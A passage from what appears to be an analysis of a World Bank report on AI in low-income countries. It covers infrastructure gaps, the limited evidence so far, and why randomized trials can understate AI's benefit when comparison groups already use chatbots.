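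The Bank itself makes the claim conditional on governments closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions, which is slow work. It acknowledges that "infrastructure is not built overnight", and that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity. Only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. The Bank also finds little definitive evidence so far that AI has sped up growth, created better jobs or improved public services at scale. A case study in its report describes the shortcomings of using phone data to identify poor people in Bangladesh and concludes that the method is not yet a solution.

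### What trials of a fast-changing technology can show

The Bank wants better evidence on which pilots work. Wani, writing for the Center for Global Development, argues that this evidence may be hard to get from ordinary trials, because AI changes quickly and many people already use it.

Trials can understate or miss the benefit of AI if people in the comparison group use it too. In the Kenyan business trial, 36% of owners already used ChatGPT at least weekly. Suppose an AI adviser raises profits by 10%, but 36% of the comparison group get the same benefit from their own chatbot. The trial would then find a gain of only about 6%, and would need more than twice as many participants to detect it as it would to detect 10%. A government that took the 6% as the value of AI itself would underestimate that value.

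This problem is smallest among the extreme poor, because few of them use AI yet. A trial in a village where nobody has used a chatbot can still compare people with and without one, though this will become harder as AI services on basic phones spread.

Results also go out of date at different speeds. A finding that a model gave poor advice in 2023 is weak evidence about a model released in 2026. But Kilkari's rejected phone records, the clinicians who ignored well-founded alerts and the parents who stopped using a chatbot within days reflect how people and institutions behave, which a new model changes less. Researchers could keep their trial results useful for longer by letting the model improve during the study and recording who was reached, who kept using the tool and what they did with the advice, as well as the final outcome. A government could then update an old estimate of the advice's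 quality without repeating the whole trial.
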